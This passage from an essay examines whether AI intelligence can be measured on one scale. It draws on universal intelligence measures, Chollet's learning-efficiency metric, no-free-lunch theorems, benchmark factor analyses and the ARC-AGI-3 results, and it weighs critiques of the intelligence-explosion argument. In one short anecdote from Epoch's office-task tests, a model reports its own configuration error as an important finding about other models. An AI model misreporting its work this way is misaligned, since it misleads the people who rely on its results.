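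But a general factor in people doesn't give us a scale for machines. A correlation describes how the members of one group differ from each other. Among people, long arms tend to go with long legs, because tall people have both. That doesn't help us rank a gorilla, with its long arms and short legs, against a kangaroo, with its short arms and long legs, by limb length. People have brains of roughly the same design, and AI systems needn't share it.

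François Chollet, another AI researcher, uses a similar comparison in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). If you tested many people at sprinting, swimming, sit-ups and basketball, their results would correlate, and you could calculate a general factor of physical fitness. But that factor would cover only things people can do, and the fittest person in the world would still die on the surface of Venus. Intelligence tests have the same bias because they include only tasks that people can do. People can be surprisingly bad at tasks outside that range. For example, they are good at finding a short route through a set of points, but they do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb at finding the longest route.

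The tests also assume that a good answer indicates a wider ability, which isn't true of machines. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 with methods that were useless for anything but similar board games, although many people in the 1970s had thought that chess required the whole range of human reasoning. In the 1960s, a program called ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests, but its programmer had already worked out how to solve them. Legg and Hutter point out that a collection of such programs might get a respectable IQ score and be almost useless at anything else.

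The abilities of machines may still be related. Developers often train one model on many subjects, and a company with a limited budget may find it easiest to improve a product where it is weakest. Either practice could make abilities rise together, for reasons that have nothing to do with human brains. Researchers can find out whether abilities do rise together only by testing many AI systems. Some have now done so, and the next section covers their results.

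### A universal score

Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that didn't depend on human tests at all. They collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and boiled them down to "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Then they turned this into mathematics. An agent takes actions, and its environment responds with observations and rewards. The rewards in any one environment can add up to at most 1. The agent's universal intelligence is

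Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where π is the agent, μ is an environment, and the sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate. V is the total reward the agent can expect there. K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit one about a millionth.

The weights favour simple environments because Legg and Hutter think intelligent agents should prefer simple explanations. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and continues with 58, but 58 would be the wrong answer on an intelligence test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to relate intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to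 simplicity.

On this measure Deep Blue scores very low, because it can only play chess. A crude program that records which actions have worked well does better, since it can learn a little almost anywhere. AIXI scores highest. It is a theoretical agent that considers every possible environment, weights each by its simplicity, and picks the action with the best expected result. No computer can run AIXI, or even calculate K exactly. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) acknowledges that this makes it hard to build a practical test.

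More fundamentally, Υ is a weighted total, so the problem of ranking A and B returns. The weights depend on the "reference machine", the idealised computer that runs the programs, because a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. Legg and Hutter knew that changing the machine could change which of two agents scored higher, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple.

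Hutter later helped to show how large the effect can be. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes an environment where rewards depend on an agent's first action. If that action is the one AIXI would take, the agent never gets any reward again. Any other action brings the maximum reward forever. If the reference machine gives this environment 99.9 per cent of the weight, AIXI scores almost 0 and any agent that starts differently scores almost 1. With another reference machine, an agent that does nothing counts as nearly the most intelligent one possible.

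Leike and Hutter regard these reference machines as unnatural, but nobody has found a natural one that everyone should use. The choice of machine also affects AIXI, which uses the same kind of weights to make decisions. With bad weights it may never learn to act well, although *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that making it explore more can help.

Leike and Hutter also proved that no agent dominates any other across all the environments a computer could simulate. For any agent, some environment rewards exactly what it does and punishes any other behavior. If "better at everything" covers every conceivable environment, nothing like system C can exist. But few people would care that a machine does badly in a world designed to punish correct answers. The result supports keeping the words "that matter" in Bostrom's definition, but it gives little reason to think superintelligence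 is impossible.

The score also always lies between 0 and 1. Chalmers's series of machines needed 49 generations, each 10 per cent more intelligent than the one before. An agent that starts at 0.5 on this scale has room for only seven such gains, because the eighth would take it past 1. Ability need not level off soon, though, because a large gain in ability may barely change the score. If the shortest program that describes some problem in medicine is 1,000 bits long, an agent that went from hopeless to perfect at that problem would add less than 10⁻³⁰⁰ to its score, even though the world might change a great deal.

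### How fast a system learns

Chollet objects to measuring intelligence by performance, because a developer can make a system skilled at almost any task with enough built-in knowledge or practice data. OpenAI trained a system on 45,000 years' worth of the video game Dota 2, and it beat top human players. Once the public could play against it, people who weren't champions found reliable ways to win within days. Chollet considers skill a product of intelligence, which he defines as how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

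In simplified form, each task contributes

value × skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

Chollet then averages over a chosen range of tasks, which he calls the scope. Generalization difficulty runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the test differs from the practice material. It is 0 if the simplest program that performs perfectly on the practice material also passes the test. "Priors" measures how much of the solution the system had before it started, and "experience" measures how much new and relevant information it received during practice.

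Suppose two systems start with the same priors of 0.2 and reach the same skill on a task whose generalization difficulty is 0.6. The first needs 0.4 units of experience, so its ratio is 0.6/(0.2 + 0.4), or 1. The second needs 1.0, so its ratio is 0.6/(0.2 + 1.0), or 0.5. On this task the first system is twice as intelligent, although both end up equally good at it.

This formula yields a number, but Chollet denies that it provides one absolute scale, and he criticises Legg and Hutter for seeking one. The result depends on which tasks are in the scope and how much value somebody places on each. He thinks human tasks are the only scope we can sensibly use at present. He agrees with Kelly that human intelligence is specialised, but he doesn't think it is the limit. He sees no reason to assume in advance that a machine couldn't learn more efficiently than people do or cover a broader scope.

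The two measures can give the same machine opposite ratings. Legg and Hutter judge an agent by its results, however it gets them, and would accept an absurdly large table of stored answers if it worked. They also reject the idea that using fewer computing resources makes something more intelligent. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they say, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. Chollet's measure mainly counts information rather than computing power, but it would give a finished table of answers a low score because the table no longer learns anything.

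Performance is closer than learning efficiency to what worries people about superintelligence. A system that had read everything ever written and beat the best humans at every important task would meet Bostrom's definition, even if it had learned inefficiently. Efficiency would still affect how fast it could then master fields where experience is hard to get, such as drug trials.

Chollet also designed a benchmark, ARC, whose puzzles show a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. A system's score is the share of puzzles it solves, which is still a measure of skill. Measuring intelligence in Chollet's sense would also require knowing how much relevant knowledge and practice went into the system. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that such a benchmark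 may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than intelligence in general. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people mean by the word. Chollet might not object, since he says there may be many valid definitions and his is meant to be useful.

### What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

Kelly offers trade-offs as an engineer's rule. The "no-free-lunch" theorems prove something much narrower than the similar claim people sometimes cite them for, which is that no general-purpose problem-solver can exist.

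Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, state a theorem about searching a finite set of places, each of which has one of a finite set of values. An algorithm checks one place at a time, never checks the same place twice, and learns only the values it finds. All such algorithms perform equally well on average over every possible assignment of values to places, with equal weight on each assignment. This holds after any number of steps and for any measure of success based on the values found.

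If each of four boxes may or may not contain a prize, there are 16 possible arrangements. Suppose all 16 are equally likely. Whichever box you open first has a prize in 8 of them, and what you find there doesn't change the odds for the other boxes, so a clever strategy for choosing boxes does no better on average than a silly one.

Now suppose you know that exactly two boxes contain prizes. Six arrangements remain, and every strategy still takes 5/3 openings on average to find a prize. Strategy starts to matter if you also know that the prizes are always in neighbouring boxes, which leaves only three arrangements: boxes 1 and 2, 2 and 3, or 3 and 4. Opening box 2 first, and then box 3 if necessary, takes 4/3 openings on average, while working from left to right takes 2.

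The difference is that the set of six arrangements is "closed under permutation", meaning that shuffling the boxes always gives an arrangement in the set. Shuffling can separate neighbouring prizes, so the set of three isn't closed. Igel and Toussaint report that, when every arrangement in a set is equally likely, all algorithms tie if and only if the set is closed. Closed sets are rare; by their formula, only 31 of the 65,535 possible sets of arrangements of four boxes are closed. Practical problems usually don't form closed sets, because similar solutions tend to have similar results. For example, moving one bolt on a bridge rarely turns the best design into the worst.

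A matching theorem applies to learning. Averaged over every possible way of labelling things "yes" or "no", every learner labels 50 per cent of unseen examples correctly. But almost all of those labellings are noise, unlike real data. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, found that real datasets from very different fields can be compressed a great deal, which random data can't. They also rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, into images, and found that networks designed for computer vision still picked up real patterns in them.

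Legg and Hutter can dismiss the theorems as an objection to universal intelligence because their measure doesn't weight all problems equally. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011), by Lattimore and Hutter, proves that when simpler problems get more weight, some algorithms do better on average than others.

David Wolpert, who published the first of these theorems, argues in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that knowing the world isn't uniform isn't enough to choose an algorithm for it. An algorithm does well to the extent that its assumptions match the problems it's used on. So the theorems allow for a very general intelligence in a world with plenty of structure, but they don't establish how general it could be, and the structure of the world doesn't guarantee that anyone will build it.

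### Do the replies to Kelly succeed?

In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares agree that intelligence isn't a single number. They also accept that more computing power may not always bring more intelligence, and that more intelligence may not always bring more power. But they point out that animal intelligence isn't a single number either, and people still "blow chimpanzees out of the water". A similar gap could open between AI and us.

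This is a good answer to the charge that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. It can even be made stronger with Kelly's own example. People don't dominate squirrels, who would beat us easily at remembering acorns, but people decide whether the wood gets cut down. An AI system could have some ridiculous weaknesses and still be far more powerful than we are. (How much of humanity's power belongs to individual minds and how much to societies is a separate dispute, which comes up later.)

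The reply is weaker as an argument about how far intelligence can grow. The chimpanzee comparison shows that there is a large gap below us, but not that there is another above us or that engineers could cross it in a few years. Yudkowsky and Soares add that brains have limitations that machines don't, and that it would be very convenient if AI stopped improving close to the human range. That seems right to me, but it only gives a reason to doubt that the limit is near the human range, without estimating where the limit is.

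Chalmers's reply requires only a capacity G that helps to create systems with more G, and another capacity H that people care about and that rises with G. It doesn't require ranking a parrot against a dolphin, so it avoids Kelly's objection to a single scale.

It still leaves two things to prove. The first is that G amplifies itself strongly enough, which again depends on the returns to research. The second is that H keeps rising substantially as G grows. A correlation among people can't establish this, for the reasons already given, and even a perfectly reliable link between G and H might not be enough. Suppose H = 10G/(G + 4). When G is 1, H is 2. If G then doubles ten times, to 1,024, H rises at every step but reaches only 9.96. It can never reach 10, so even an explosion in G would improve H less than fivefold.

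Some abilities have a limit. Once you can play noughts and crosses perfectly, being cleverer doesn't help. Kelly thinks the same is true of reason in general. He notes that temperature, space and speed all seem to be finite, and asks why humans couldn't already be at or just below the maximum.

We already know that humans are not at the limit for many abilities. Kelly himself says that machines exceed us at arithmetic and memory. His question of whether the limit is the human level makes sense only for abilities in which no machine has yet passed people, and he has no measurement of the limit for those either. He also complained in 2017 that nobody had evidence of AI performance growing exponentially, but METR's time horizons are now some evidence of it.

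An intelligence explosion could happen even if intelligence has limits, as long as they are far enough above us in the abilities that matter. Neither Kelly nor his critics have shown how far above us those limits are. Kelly concedes that he could be wrong, and that the chance of some kind of AI singularity is "greater than zero". His own list of possible minds includes one that can create a greater mind, which can create a greater one still.

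## Do tests of AI systems show one ability or many?

Spearman found the general factor in people by looking at which test scores were correlated. Several researchers have now used the same approach with AI systems. Their results matter for Chalmers's version of the explosion argument, which depends on the abilities people care about rising along with the ability to build better AI.

### How one number sums up 41 tests

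A single benchmark is useful for a few years at most, because at first every model scores close to zero and later all the good ones score close to 100 per cent. To compare models over longer periods, Epoch AI combines results from 41 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). METR used Anthropic's internal version of this index to measure the company's acceleration.

The method comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Epoch AI assumes that each model has a single capability number, C, much like a chess player's rating. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

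score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

If a model's capability equals a test's difficulty, its expected score is 50 per cent. The slope sets how quickly the score changes around that point. In Epoch AI's example, WeirdML (a set of machine-learning problems) and ARC-AGI-1 (the current name for Chollet's original ARC puzzles) both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21 respectively. The last row of the table applies the formula to Claude Fable 5.2, which had an ECI of 174 in November 2026.

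| Capability (ECI) | Expected WeirdML score | Expected ARC-AGI-1 score |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 174 | 91% | over 99% |

The formula can also convert a score into a capability. A model that gets 59 per cent on WeirdML and a different model that gets 72 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 both come out at about 150, though they haven't taken the same test. Epoch estimates the tests' difficulties and slopes together with the models' capabilities, using models that have taken several of the tests. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10 and 90 per cent. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The calculation doesn't use release dates or computing power, so the method doesn't assume the rise in the index over time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, proposes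 using the index to detect sudden accelerations in capability.

A single capability number is a strong assumption. Every slope is positive, so the model with the higher C should score higher on every benchmark. Among the three imaginary systems in the previous section, A was better at mathematics and B at negotiation. Under the formula, at least one of these differences must be due to chance.

Real models also swap ranks from one index to another. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares two leading models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had an ECI of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had 164, but Fable led by 167 to 164 on a separate index for software engineering. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI even if it is very good in its own field.

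Evidence that AI has one general ability has to come from how strongly the test scores correlate. An ECI score isn't evidence of this, because the method would produce a number even from unrelated tests.

### How strongly the scores go together

To measure this, researchers borrow factor analysis from psychology. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) treats tasks as exam questions and models as the students, and stresses that the analogy is "mathematical (rather than cognitive)". The first factor is, roughly, the weighted combination of tests that accounts for as much as possible of the differences between models. If n tests all correlate with each other at ρ, the simplest version of the calculation gives it a share of

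(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

Five unrelated tests give a share of 20 per cent, and five tests that correlate at 0.9 give 92 per cent.

In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found a share of 66 per cent across 591 models. Most later figures are higher. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75 per cent for 156 models on ten popular benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports 79.4 per cent for recent frontier models and cites another 2026 study that found 72 per cent. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports the highest figure, 90 per cent, but uses only 19 models and five benchmarks, two of which are mathematics tests. It gives the usual figure for people as 40 to 60 per cent.

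These shares are far too large to be due to chance. In *One Capability or Many?*, the first component accounts for as much variation as 9.53 of the twelve tests would separately. Random data would rarely give more than 1.79, and no other component exceeded what chance would produce. The 79.4 and 90 per cent figures are slightly inflated, though, because they come from principal component analysis. As *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains, this method treats all variation as shared, including measurement errors and the quirks of a particular test. The 75 per cent figure comes from a method that allows for such quirks.

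The studies agree much less about what the general factor leaves unexplained, and they don't establish a settled list of the abilities that AI systems have. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, a second component explains a further 7 per cent of the variation. The same paper found almost no correlation (0.04) between a programming test and a hard test of general knowledge, though some of its correlations rest on as few as five models. Ryan Burnell and others concluded in 2023, from 29 models and 27 tasks, that three factors fitted better than one: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Epoch found a second dimension in its own data and nicknamed it "Claudiness", because Claude models did better on agentic tasks, and worse on mathematics and vision, than their general level suggested.

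The size of the first factor also depends on which models are in the sample. Suppose each score on five tests is the sum of a model's general level and a quirk specific to that test, and that the general level has nine times the variance of each quirk. Any two tests then correlate at 0.9, which gives the 92 per cent above. If we keep only models of similar strength, so that the two variances are equal, the correlation falls to 0.5 and the share to 60 per cent. Mixing small old models with large new ones will therefore produce a large general factor, much as vocabulary and running speed correlate among children aged five to fifteen because both improve with age. But the first factor's share is still 79.4 per cent among frontier models, which suggests that this isn't the whole explanation.

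### Why the scores might rise together

A general factor in test scores could arise without a general ability inside the models. Scale could produce the factor, because a larger model trained on more text usually does better at nearly everything. Shared training data could also produce it. Companies train their models on much the same public text, which covers law, chemistry and programming, and a company that cleans up its copy may improve its model in all three.

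Developers' choices could have the same effect. Every leading company wants its models to be good at mathematics and coding, and the company with the most money may lead in both, even if practice at one doesn't help with the other. Companies also know which benchmarks customers look at. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, note that developers sometimes train a model specifically to do well on a benchmark.

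Why the scores go together matters for what would happen in an intelligence explosion. If learning to do AI research also makes a model better at planning or medicine, those abilities should rise without anyone working on them. If the scores go together because companies pay to improve all of them, an ability could fall behind as soon as the company stopped paying for it. Correlations between scores across finished models can't show which explanation is right. A better test would be to train two copies of a model that differ only in how much mathematics they practise, and compare them on an unrelated skill.

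### Where the abilities come apart

Even with a large general factor, models can have odd weaknesses. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), which Google researchers published in November, tests for them with 544 questions that most people find easy. The researchers started from questions that some model had got wrong, but the five best of 18 models still got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single try. Their average fell to 86 per cent when a question counted only if they answered it and its close variants correctly on every try. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text.

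The drop to 86 per cent is less serious than it sounds, because a model with a 97 per cent chance of being right each time, independently, would get five answers in a row right 86 per cent of the time. People also make mistakes. Four people answered each of the 136 original questions, and 90.8 per cent of their individual answers were right, even after the researchers had removed questions that fewer than three of the four could solve. All four were right on only 86 of the 136 questions. That measures agreement between people rather than one person's consistency, so it isn't a fair comparison with the models' 86 per cent, but it is a reason not to assume that people are perfectly reliable.

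Other vision tests show much larger gaps. *GestaltBench* (2026) tests whether models can combine small visual cues into a whole. On one family of tasks, the best model scored 88 per cent and people averaged 71; on another, the best model scored 18 per cent and people averaged 89. Every model scored below 10 per cent on at least six of the twelve families, while people's scores were fairly even across them, though only seven people took part. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which has 2,876 questions on everyday visual tasks such as counting, also reports consistent weaknesses in models.

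#### Epoch's own work

In October 2026, Epoch ran a broader test, giving six models eleven tasks from its own office work, such as designing graphics, researching data centres and planning experiments (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got about as much background as a new employee would, and one attempt per task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both met 65 per cent of the requirements on average.

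Hong and colleagues still count 65 per cent as a failure, because someone has to find and fix the remaining mistakes. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but gave them too few tokens, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. The AI systems did best on clearly defined tasks such as coding, and worst on tasks that required judgement.

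A month later, Epoch tested six newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard for employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65, though the two had roughly tied on the ECI. If Epoch again gave each model one attempt at about a dozen tasks, some of that gap could be luck. But it's hard to see how anyone could have predicted it from the ECI.

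Mollick (2026) came to a similar view in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* after using Fable 5.2 before its release. He thinks it is "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer, and that its remaining gaps no longer involve simple errors. *Humanity's First Exam* suggests that simple errors still happen, but so rarely that a single try seldom reveals them.

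We can't tell from these tests how common the weaknesses are, because their designers went looking for them. Epoch, for example, dropped a chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it. The factor studies, by contrast, probably exaggerate how closely abilities are correlated, because they rely on popular benchmarks, which developers train for and computers can often grade. A fair sample would require a list of all the tasks that matter, which nobody has.

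### A weakness that lasted six months

In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* introduced a set of small video games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to win. People could solve every game, while the best models scored below 1 per cent. A blog post from the spring, *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, reports 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. The later scores are from ARC Prize's results page.

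| Date (2026) | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.95% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% |

The jump is partly due to how ARC Prize ran the test. In its standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. In a second setup, the developer's software preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's best score as 62.7 per cent in the standard setup and 99.9 per cent in the second. At low reasoning effort, the scores were 17.5 and 98.0 per cent.

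The setup can change which model scores highest. GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score falls to 70.3 per cent in the standard setup, where Fable 5.2 gets 79 per cent. OpenAI had complained about this over the summer, when it got GPT-5.6 past Claude Opus 5 by changing some settings. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes Chollet's reply that software built to solve the benchmark is not allowed, but general settings "available to all API users" are fair. So the July score for GPT-5.6 was probably too low. Even without the extra help, scores rose from under 1 per cent to 62.7 per cent in about half a year, which is very fast.

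GPT-6 Astra also learned the games quickly. With the developer's software, it needed fewer moves than the typical human player on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure, which is closer to Chollet's idea of intelligence as efficient learning than a plain score is. But ARC Prize doesn't call the model a general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life.

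Not every model caught up. Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 both score 96.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, and they score 81.7 and 83.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. But on ARC-AGI-3, Inkling scores 2.55 per cent and Sonnet scores 72.44. In Epoch's formula, a single capability number could explain the results on both ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 only if the slope for ARC-AGI-3 were about thirty times the slope for ARC-AGI-2. Differences in setup might account for part of the gap, but it looks much more like the result of a separate skill that some developers have taught their models and others haven't.

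So a list of things AI can't do goes out of date quickly. The visual weaknesses may soon disappear too, but they may not, since progress on one benchmark is little guide to how hard the next problem is. Mantell and Stewart report that in the card game Slay the Spire, the best models went in six months from struggling to win at all to winning over 90 per cent of games at the basic difficulty. At the hardest difficulty, the best model still won only 20 per cent, against an estimated 85 per cent for top human players.

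### Reading the index as a growth curve

One number works fairly well for comparing current models. A model 30 points ahead on the ECI will almost certainly be better at most office tasks, but a lead of two or three points doesn't help much in predicting which model will be better at a particular job.

The growth equations also require a measure of how much ability has grown, and the ECI can't provide one, even in principle. Suppose we define a model's "strength" as e^(C/10). Epoch's formula, rewritten in terms of strength, predicts exactly the same benchmark scores, but a steady rise of 15 points a year in C becomes a 4.5-fold increase in strength every year. The same test results therefore fit linear growth on one scale and exponential growth on the other. Chalmers ran into this difficulty when he tried to say what a 10 per cent gain in intelligence was.

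The ECI has no maximum, but this follows from its formula and isn't evidence about intelligence. A model with perfect scores on every benchmark would have no definite ECI, because any sufficiently high number would fit. The index can keep rising only while people can write and grade tests that the best models fail. If it levelled off, progress might have stopped, or testers might just have run out of hard questions.

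The index can also rise when some abilities do not. If models kept improving at coding and mathematics but stopped improving at vision or at judging which experiments are worth running, their ECI could still go up for years.

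## Does intelligence belong to a single machine or to a society?

Benchmarks and indexes score one model at a time, but people rarely solve hard problems alone. They use languages, tools and libraries that other people made, and most scientists work in teams. Some critics conclude that self-improvement happens in whole societies, and that arguments for an intelligence explosion are wrong to place it inside a single mind.

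### Chollet's case against the lone machine

François Chollet made this argument in November 2017, two years before he proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system learns. He called the essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, though Chollet now lists it on his website as *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. Eliezer Yudkowsky quoted it at length and answered it point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded.)

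Chollet argues that a person's intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture as well as a brain. He doubts that a newborn human brain would survive more than a few days in an octopus's body. Children who grow up in the wild can't acquire language when they return to other people. A gifted person 10,000 years ago would probably have learned a single language of fewer than 5,000 words, and nobody would have taught them to read.

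Chollet argues that if brains mattered most, people with extremely high IQs would have taken over the world by now. He infers that the environment, rather than the brain, currently limits people. He writes that most human intelligence lies outside our heads, in books, computers, mathematics and science, and that "our brains are modules in a cognitive system much larger than ourselves".

Chollet then argues that no individual could build a superhuman AI alone, so civilisation will have to do it, through the work of countless people. The finished AI won't be able to build a better one by itself, "no more than any of us can", but will join civilisation and help to produce the next one. Better tools have helped people make better tools for thousands of years, and Chollet thinks this loop has brought only linear progress. In his view, physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between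 1900 and 1950.

Chollet calls recursive self-improvement "absolutely a real thing" in an AI Podcast Clips interview (*François Chollet*), but he expects improving one part of a system to make another part the bottleneck.

### Is an AI system like one person?

The argument is weakest where it moves from people to AI. A person has one brain, which runs at a fixed speed and lasts one lifetime, but an AI system needn't have any of those limits. In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky gives the example of the board game Go, which people learned to play well over many generations, with the help of teachers and records of old games. The program AlphaGo Zero started from scratch, played against itself, and within three days was far better than any human player.

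The example of Go refutes the general rule that no single system can get much further than civilisation has, but it doesn't show that AI research is also an exception. Go has fixed rules that a computer can simulate perfectly, so a program can practise indefinitely.

Yudkowsky also mentions a chess game that Garry Kasparov won against thousands of people, who coordinated their moves in an online forum led by four chess masters. He takes the result as evidence that human brains combine inefficiently, because speech passes so little information between them. That seems fair, although Kasparov had learned from centuries of other people's chess.

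The argument from high IQs is even weaker. Human brains all have nearly the same design, so we can learn little from their differences about what a very different design could do. Yudkowsky points out that the same reasoning would imply that no human could reach the Moon, because even the cleverest chimpanzee failed to build a rocket.

A simpler problem with the comparison is that a few thousand people at a company can build the next AI system using chips, electricity and published research from the rest of civilisation. If AI systems replaced those people, the supplies would still arrive. The AI systems would therefore need to do the work of a research company, which is a much smaller job than doing the work of civilisation.

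The supplies could still hold them back, as Chollet says. Even Yudkowsky guesses that researchers who thought a thousand times faster might make progress only 50 times faster, and that giving today's researchers processors a thousand times as fast would speed them up at most fivefold. The evidence on how far thinking can replace computing power is still mixed.

### Civilisation's own record

Chollet's claim that progress is linear fits some of the recent history of science, where diminishing returns have offset much of the extra effort. Yudkowsky broadly agrees about recent science, but blames bureaucracy. He answers the wider claim about progress with a graph of world output, which has grown exponentially despite every bottleneck.

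But exponential growth isn't an explosion, so a better reply to Chollet is that the growth rate itself has risen. For most of recorded history the world economy took centuries to double, and it now takes roughly 25 years. Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, accepts that growth has sped up rapidly in the past, but thinks recent trends in the economy and computer hardware are a reason to doubt that it will happen again.

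Economists commonly explain the past acceleration of growth as a loop in which more people had more ideas, and better ideas fed more people. The loop weakened when richer families began to have fewer children. AI could restore it if better ideas once again led to more researchers. The history of civilisation therefore doesn't give us much reason to rule out an intelligence explosion, or to expect a fast one, since the earlier acceleration took thousands of years.

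### Can a mind design a better one?

In his 2021 *New Yorker* essay *Why Computers Won’t Make Themselves Smarter*, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang questioned the idea that a machine could repeatedly make itself smarter. One reader's summary explains his argument in terms of IQ. For people to have an intelligence explosion, someone with an IQ of 100 would have to know how to raise it to 120, and then at 120 know how to raise it further. Perhaps only someone with an IQ of 300 could take such a step, but even that wouldn't prove that the next step would follow.

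Chiang also discusses compilers, the programs that translate code into instructions a computer can run. A compiler that makes other programs faster can make itself faster too, by compiling its own code. But this works only once, because the faster compiler turns the same code into the same program, just more quickly.

Like Chollet, Chiang thinks that recursive self-improvement happens "at the level of human civilization as a whole". De Vries quotes this claim and mostly accepts it in *Until Its Time Comes*. Chiang also looks for the danger in society. Olsen's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* reports an interview in which he said that most fears about technology are really fears about how capitalism will use it against us.

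The compiler is a good example of a loop that stops producing improvements, because nothing in it supplies a new idea. The IQ example is less convincing. People can't redesign their own brains, but engineers often redesign AI systems, now with AI's help. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. Chiang is still right that one successful step doesn't guarantee another.

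### Jordan's markets

Michael Jordan, a statistician and computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks it is misleading to treat a language model as one intelligence. In *A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI*, Jordan (2025) calls it a "collectivist" artefact because its users are indirectly interacting with the huge number of people whose writing went into it. He finds it just as reasonable to compare a model to a culture as to a person. He prefers to compare AI systems in general to a market, where many people and machines take part, each knowing things the others don't.

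His most useful point is that more data can't cure every kind of ignorance. A larger sample gives a better estimate of a country's average income. But a supplier who knows a product is bad has a reason to hide it, and collecting more data doesn't usually remove that reason. Economists call this "information asymmetry" and deal with it by designing contracts.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a buyer's test passes 5 per cent of bad products and 80 per cent of good ones, and a product that passes earns its supplier £1 million. If the buyer charges £60,000 to enter the test, a supplier with a bad product loses £10,000 on average, while a supplier with a good one gains £740,000. Suppliers who know their products are bad will stay away, so the buyer doesn't have to find out what they know. The rules of the market keep these suppliers out, which a cleverer buyer might not have managed alone.

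Knowledge can also be local without anyone hiding it. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, is accurate overall, but Jordan notes that scientists who relied on it for certain unusual proteins could be far too confident in the results. He proposes correcting the predictions with the scientists' own measurements.

All this counts against the idea that a machine could run the world from one place by thinking hard enough. It counts much less against an intelligence explosion in AI research, where one company owns the code, runs the experiments and can read all the results.

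### A society inside a model

*Science* published the newest version of the critique in March 2026. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, argue that the usual picture of a single mind raising itself to godlike intelligence is "almost certainly wrong in its most fundamental assumption". Unlike Chollet, they expect an explosion, but they think several have already happened, each through a new way of combining minds rather than through better brains. Language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions outlast their members. The Sumerian accounting system worked even though a scribe who kept its grain accounts didn't understand what it did for the economy.

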